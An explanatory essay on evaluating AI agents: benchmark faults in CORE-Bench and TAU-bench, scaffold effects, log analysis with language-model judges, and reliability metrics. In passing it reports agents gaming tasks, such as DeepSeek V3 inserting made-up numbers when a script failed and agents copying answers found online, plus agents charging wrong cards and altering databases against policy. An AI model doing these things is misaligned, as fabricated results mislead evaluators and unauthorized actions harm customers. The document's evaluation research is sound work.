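Some faults had helped the agents instead. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used agents' logs to check all 45 tasks and found problems in 31. Fifteen tasks had errors. In one, the question asked for the highest value on a chart, but the answer key gave the lowest. Twenty tasks, including four of those fifteen, had shortcuts that let an agent answer without reproducing the paper. For example, an agent could guess the label of a blue line from the order in which a common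 plotting library assigns colors.

The researchers removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 90% on it, a little below the December figure of 95%, and several agents with newer models scored 97% or more. The shortcuts may have inflated the December score somewhat, but agents can do these tasks without them.

### One scaffold for every model

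HAL ran many models in the same scaffold so that differences in their scores would reflect the models. The CORE-Bench result casts doubt on that method. Kapoor compared the two scaffolds on four Claude models, and HAL's *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* pages give the scores, each from a single run:

| Model | CORE-Agent | CORE-Agent, high reasoning effort | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
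| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Claude Code outscored CORE-Agent with three of the four models. With Opus 4.1 it scored nine points lower, but that is a difference of only four tasks, and it disappears when CORE-Agent runs at high effort. Because the benchmark is so small, only the 36-point gap for Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance could explain at both effort settings.

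The scaffold also determines which Opus model looks better. At the standard setting, Opus 4.1 scores nine points higher than Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent but 36 points lower with Claude Code. Someone who read the leaderboard in late November would have concluded that Anthropic's newer model was worse at reproducing research. Using one scaffold for every model is a fair test only if the scaffold suits them all about equally well. Kapoor wrote that the team had always known this assumption might fail one day.

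Kapoor suggested two explanations without choosing between them. Anthropic may have trained its 4.5 models to work especially well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. If the training explanation is right, companies that build products on other firms' models are at a disadvantage, because developers can train their models to fit their own scaffolds.

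Later results don't fully fit either explanation. Nadgir and colleagues ran three models on v1.1, each with three scaffolds: its developer's own (Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI), the open-source OpenCode, and CORE-Agent. Reasoning settings varied somewhat between the runs.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
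| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, which suggests that the scaffold's instructions don't hold back strong models in general. CORE-Agent had an advantage in this comparison because it could spend five hours on a task, while the other scaffolds had only 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts. Even with the extra time, GPT-5.4 did far worse with CORE-Agent than with Codex CLI. All three models did better with their developer's scaffold than with OpenCode, as expected if the training explanation is right, but gaps of 8 to 10 points on 39 tasks could be chance.

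One task shows how model and scaffold interact. It asked for an accuracy measure from a classifier written with the machine learning library PyTorch. In CORE-Agent, the links to the paper's data were broken. GPT-5.4 left the links broken, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6, also running in CORE-Agent, recreated the links and passed. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 fixed a different bug and computed the right number, but time ran out before the scaffold collected the answer.

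Nadgir and colleagues found that agents that diagnosed a fault and fixed it directly succeeded 95% of the time, while those that rewrote the paper's code from scratch succeeded 68% of the time. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because harder tasks force more rewrites. Codex CLI agents used direct fixes 82% of the time, and CORE-Agent used them 49% of the time.

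Agents with similar total scores can also have different abilities. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved each task with at least one of the three scaffolds.

Even an update to a scaffold can change a score. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with an older version of Codex CLI than with a newer one, in which it ran fewer commands and produced a quarter as much output. Kapoor argued that AI companies should disclose the scaffold behind every score they publish, which most do not. This evidence suggests they should disclose its version too. For HAL, Kapoor considered looking for scaffolds that suit particular models. That could better show what each model can do, but would make it harder to tell how much of a difference between two agents came from their models.

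### What "solved" leaves out

Kapoor named two ways in which real reproduction may be harder than the benchmark. CORE-Bench leaves out code that takes more than 45 minutes to run, and it requires only a few specific results from each paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) argues that drawing on CodeOcean biases the benchmark toward projects that are already reproducible. Siegel and colleagues did this on purpose, because they wanted to test whether agents can run research code and needed a known answer for each task. A high score therefore can't show that an agent would recognize a paper whose results do not hold up.

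The team had also written a private test set from different papers, which it planned to use once an agent passed 80%. Kapoor announced in December 2025 that the team would open it. The team does not appear to have published results under that name, but it may have used the tasks in CORE-Bench OOD ("out-of-distribution"), which Nadgir and colleagues released in June 2026. Nadgir and colleagues started from 30 tasks written at the same time as CORE-Bench Hard, but they do not identify those tasks as the private set.

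Most of the tasks in CORE-Bench OOD come from engineering, physics and economics. These new disciplines partly fix the weakness the group had admitted in CORE-Bench's hold-out set. Twelve Codex CLI agents scored between 84% and 100%, about as well as on v1.1, so their skill seems to carry over to new fields. But the evidence is limited because only 19 tasks passed the checks. The researchers dropped the last five after examining tasks that these same agents had failed, which is more likely to catch errors that lower scores than errors that raise them.

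Kapoor also planned to test agents on real papers on a large scale, but no such study appears to have been published. The closest is a small randomized experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, in which five of the researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers. Each researcher made five attempts without AI and five with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4. Attempts were limited to three hours.

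The attempts without AI took 2.1 times as long as those with the agent. Five of the 25 unassisted attempts reached the time limit and none of the assisted ones did, so the true difference is probably larger. The agent did all the work after setup in 19 of its 25 sessions. Eighteen attempts with the agent matched the published result, compared with 15 without it.

The participants co-authored the study and knew when they had an agent, which could have affected how fast they worked. They also chose papers whose code they expected to run in under 45 minutes, and each attempt covered a single result. The study therefore did not test how well agents handle longer computations or whole papers.

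## What logs and repeated trials show that a single score hides

Agents' logs exposed many of the faults in CORE-Bench's tasks. The HAL team had already searched logs on a larger scale for its 2025 study to see how agents passed or failed. In 2026 the team studied whether an agent that solves a task once will solve it again, which a single run can't show.

### How the team searched the logs

The study's logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, far more than the team could read. Kapoor and Stroebl therefore used Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce in which a language model reads each log and flags a behavior the user has described. For each behavior, the team started with a simple question and refined it into a rubric, a set of written conditions for deciding whether the behavior occurred. GPT-5 then applied the rubrics.

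The rubrics cover six behaviors: violating instructions, misusing tools, hitting obstacles in the environment, correcting mistakes, verifying answers and taking shortcuts. Each benchmark has its own version of these rubrics. For example, an agent counts as verifying its answer on AssistantBench if it confirms the key facts with a second source, and on SciCode if it writes a test for its own code and passes it.

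The team searched 2,184 logs from four benchmarks. The main results cover 1,634 of these, from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench, and leave out TAU-bench Airline. Team members checked samples of the flagged logs by hand for three of the rubrics. They agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of 49 logs for one rubric, 94% of 36 for another and all 31 for the third.

These figures measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. The team did not measure how many real cases GPT-5 missed, because that would have meant reading long logs with no flags. The team also checked only one rubric per benchmark and none for SciCode, so the rates below are rough.

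### What the agents did

In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the answer to its task online, either in the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. In one of these cases, which Kirgis (2025) showed in a talk on the study, the dataset appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's web search results, and the agent opened it and found the answer. But GPT-4.1 came across an answer in a paper's summary and still went on to solve the task itself.

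On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their code. DeepSeek V3, for example, could not get a paper's script to run, so it edited the file and inserted made-up numbers. Kapoor and Stroebl report several such cases but no overall rate.

The table gives rates for three kinds of failure. The first figure in each pair is the share of failed tasks with the problem, and the second is the share of successful tasks with it.

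| Problem | AssistantBench | SciCode | CORE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an instruction | 67.0% / 44.7% | 10.5% / 0% | 62.8% / 28.1% |
| Misused a tool | 32.1% / 24.5% | 97.7% / 100% | 89.7% / 83.9% |
| Hit an obstacle in the environment | 56.4% / 2.3% | 43.8% / 28.0% | 40.3% / 10.6% |

The meaning of these rates depends on the rubric. On CORE-Bench, an agent violates an instruction when it submits a report with the wrong labels or data types, which is a formatting error. GPT-5 also flagged this violation in more than a quarter of the successful attempts, so either the rubric was stricter than the benchmark's grader or GPT-5 flagged too many attempts.

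The environment figures include crashed browsers, missing files and software packages that would not install. On AssistantBench, the rubric covers attempts that ended without a final answer, except those that ran out of steps or kept repeating a failed action. An attempt with no answer can hardly succeed, so the gap between 56.4% and 2.3% largely follows from that definition. Tool errors were a normal part of the work on SciCode and CORE-Bench, where they were about as common in successes as in failures.

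Agents that corrected a mistake were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to succeed as those that did not. Agents that verified their answers were 13% more likely to succeed on CORE-Bench, 39% on AssistantBench and 87% on SciCode, where the team counted passing any part of a task as success. These are correlations. Agents may have more room to check their work on easier tasks, which they are also more likely to pass. Kapoor and Stroebl note that a causal test would require restarting agents from the point of failure with the error fixed, which they could not afford.

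The most alarming examples come from TAU-bench Airline. Claude Opus 4.1 paid for a flight with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the charge. In another case, it charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. A benchmark scores these runs zero, the same as a run in which the agent gives up, although the cost to a customer would be very different.

Kapoor and Stroebl write that agents "often" take such actions, but they support this with eight examples, all from a scaffold whose scores they discarded. The benchmark's tasks are also unreliable. At least one doesn't specify the payment method, so an agent that charges the wrong card may sometimes be following an ambiguous instruction.

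### Test examples inside an agent

The discarded scaffold, the few-shot agent from TAU-bench's official code, puts worked examples in the model's prompt. It loaded them from a file that contained tasks from the test set. The team noticed only when it searched the logs, after spending about $1,000 on the runs. The team removed the results, and HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page now lists the Tool-Calling scaffold instead.

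Comparing the example file with the test set would have revealed the overlap before the runs, with little effort. Kapoor and Stroebl argue that the leak would have gone unnoticed without automated log analysis. Given how people usually run evaluations, they are probably right, since few would suspect a benchmark's official agent.

### The argument that log analysis is necessary

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) generalize from this experience in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Some of them work at Transluce and other organizations that build log-analysis tools. The team argues that people who rely on a benchmark score make three inferences that a pass or fail can't confirm.

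A score can misrepresent an agent's ability. Shortcuts can make it too high, as when agents on SWE-bench found the future fix for a bug in the project's version history. The score can also be too low because of faults in the setup. Transluce raised an agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

The second inference, that ability on the benchmark carries over to real work, is doubtful. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests, often because of poor code quality. The airline bookings are a reason to doubt the third inference, that a capable agent is safe to deploy.

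The paper recommends that anyone searching logs first decide which of these inferences to test, because that determines which errors matter. Someone looking for deleted databases needs to catch every case and can easily dismiss false alarms, but estimating how much a behavior affects success requires limiting both missed cases and false alarms. The log must also be complete and accurate. HAL's own airline logs did not meet this condition because they mixed the grader's actions with the agent's.

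Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate the method on TAU-bench Airline with 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the logs, the airline's policy and the answer key, asked whether a flaw in the benchmark had caused each failure, and then checked every task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. The answer key contradicted the policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and there were database or grading errors in eight.

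The main score is pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. The paper concludes that the benchmark had understated the agents' ability by nearly 50%.

The faults are well supported, because a team at Amazon had independently checked the same tasks and agreed on 41 of the 50. The increase in the average, from 20.8% on all 50 tasks to 40.0% on the half that remained, is less informative. It implies that agents scored only about 1.6% on the other half, and dropping 25 tasks that almost no agent passes will nearly double any average. The increase does not show how agents would do on corrected versions of those tasks.

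In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's rules. The same logs show that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though their pass^5 scores were similar. That difference would matter to a company choosing between the two, but 13 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that the real remedy is better benchmarks. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as agents get better at finding them. They also consider the objection that only results matter, so a clever shortcut is a success like any other. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may disappear when the environment changes.

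The third objection, which is harder to answer, is that searching logs on a large scale depends on language models, which make mistakes of their own. The authors reply that spotting one specific behavior in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task. Their results only partly support this. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found over 90% of the tasks that the manual check identified as faulty, but they flagged 35 and 33 tasks when only 25 were faulty.

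### When the judge is wrong

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested language-model judging on 2,160 rollouts from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, TAU-bench's successor. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each log and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Like most judges in deployed products, it had no answer key. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a rollout twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of rollouts. A judge that passed every rollout would have agreed on 53.4%.

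The judge passed 92.3% of the rollouts that the benchmark failed, and these cases made up almost all of the disagreement between them. To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 rollouts by hand. With the sample weighted to represent the full set, the benchmark's scoring matched their labels on whether the task was done correctly 82% of the time, and the judge matched them 58% of the time.

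In 11 of the labeled rollouts, the agent changed the database when the policy forbade it, and the judge passed all 11. In one example from the full set, an agent canceled a reservation it should have left alone. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed six of the 11. When Im also gave it the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 rollouts that the human labelers considered fully correct. A simple rule did better on these cases. It checks whether the task called for a database change and whether the log contains one. The rule caught all 11 and failed only two of the 55, but it can't determine whether an expected change was the right one.

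Im's judge had a harder task than HAL's, so the study does not refute HAL's findings. Im's judge had to decide whether a whole conversation was successful, while HAL's rubrics cover particular behaviors and the judges in the TAU-bench case had the answer key. But the study shows why measuring precision is not enough, because the judge's worst errors were failures it missed, and HAL did not measure missed failures. It also suggests using an ordinary program wherever the log records the relevant fact directly.

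### Succeeding every time

Reading logs explains individual attempts. To find out how dependable an agent is, evaluators have to repeat them. Unlike pass@k, which needs only one success in k attempts, pass^k requires all k to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, then

pass^k = q^k.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 59% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Pass@5 suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works, but an airline needs pass^5 because its agent has to handle the same request correctly for every customer.

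Average accuracy alone does not determine pass^k. An agent that always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest also has 90% accuracy, but its pass^5 is 90%. To estimate pass^k from data, Kirgis and colleagues attempt each task n times, count the c successes, and average

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

over the tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With five attempts and k = 5, a task counts only if the agent passed it every time.

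*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of twelve metrics, modeled on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The metrics fall into four groups, and each metric is scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | How the researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Attempt each task five times and compare the outcomes, the agent's actions and the resources it used |
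| Robustness | Rephrase the instructions, make tools fail or change data formats, then divide the new accuracy by the normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task and compare its answer with the result |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules and rate how serious they are |

Overall reliability is the average of the first three. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

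Outcome consistency, one of the twelve metrics, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1. If one attempt in five differs from the rest, the task scores 0.36. The metric is designed to ignore accuracy, so an agent that fails every attempt gets a perfect score.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used the 165 public GAIA tasks and the 26 TAU-bench Airline tasks that the Amazon team had found sound. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over the period while accuracy rose steadily. They found moderate reliability gains on TAU-bench and almost none on GAIA.

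### What the reliability scores show

HAL's online dashboard gives the scores for each model. These are the TAU-bench results from its pages on *Claude 3 Haiku*, an early model, and the later *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*:

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Consistency (all metrics) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
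| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

GPT-5.5 is almost four times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku but has only slightly higher outcome consistency, because the metric counts a task that an agent fails every time as consistent. The dashboard's numbers fit three attempts at each task, not the five that the paper describes. They imply that Haiku failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks every time and had mixed results on seven, compared with six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5.

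GPT-5.5 passed 18 or 19 tasks on all three attempts and 23 or 24 at least once, so its pass^3 is about 70% and its pass@3 about 90%. Haiku, an older model, passed all three attempts on at most three tasks, which makes it far less reliable by pass^3.

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how reliability is defined. Weak agents start with high scores for consistency and robustness because they fail consistently, which leaves little room for improvement. More than four-fifths of GPT-5.5's lead over Haiku in overall reliability comes from predictability. The sample is also so small that a single task changing from consistent to mixed results lowers outcome consistency by 0.034, the whole difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

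GAIA has more tasks and supports the finding better. On HAL's *Consistency on GAIA* page, the most consistent agent has an accuracy of 34.7%, an outcome consistency of 0.70 and an overall reliability of 0.72. Two other agents are more than twice as accurate, at 71.5% and 74.7%, and have higher overall reliability, at 0.82 and 0.80. Their outcome consistency is no better, at 0.70 and 0.64.

Agents have improved on some of the other metrics. Newer models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Their ability to tell which tasks they got wrong has improved on TAU-bench but not on GAIA. Most models cope well when a tool fails, but some do worse when the same request is worded differently. With reworded requests, GPT-5.2 lost about 13% of its accuracy on TAU-bench and GPT-5.5 lost none.

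Safety improved most clearly. Haiku broke a rule in about 64% of its attempts on TAU-bench, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%. The most common violation across models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A language model made these judgments by reading the logs, so Im's results are a reason to treat them with caution, especially the low rates.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a narrow sample of what agents do, and that they used only one scaffold for each. CORE-Bench showed how much a different scaffold can change a model's results. They also set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which may make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings developers choose.

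The dashboard has no models released after mid-2026. A newer test from Google DeepMind, Humanity's First Exam, measures how many easy questions a chatbot gets right every time. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4%. Agents that work through many steps have more chances to go wrong than chatbots that answer a single question, so even the best current models are probably still somewhat inconsistent when they act as agents.
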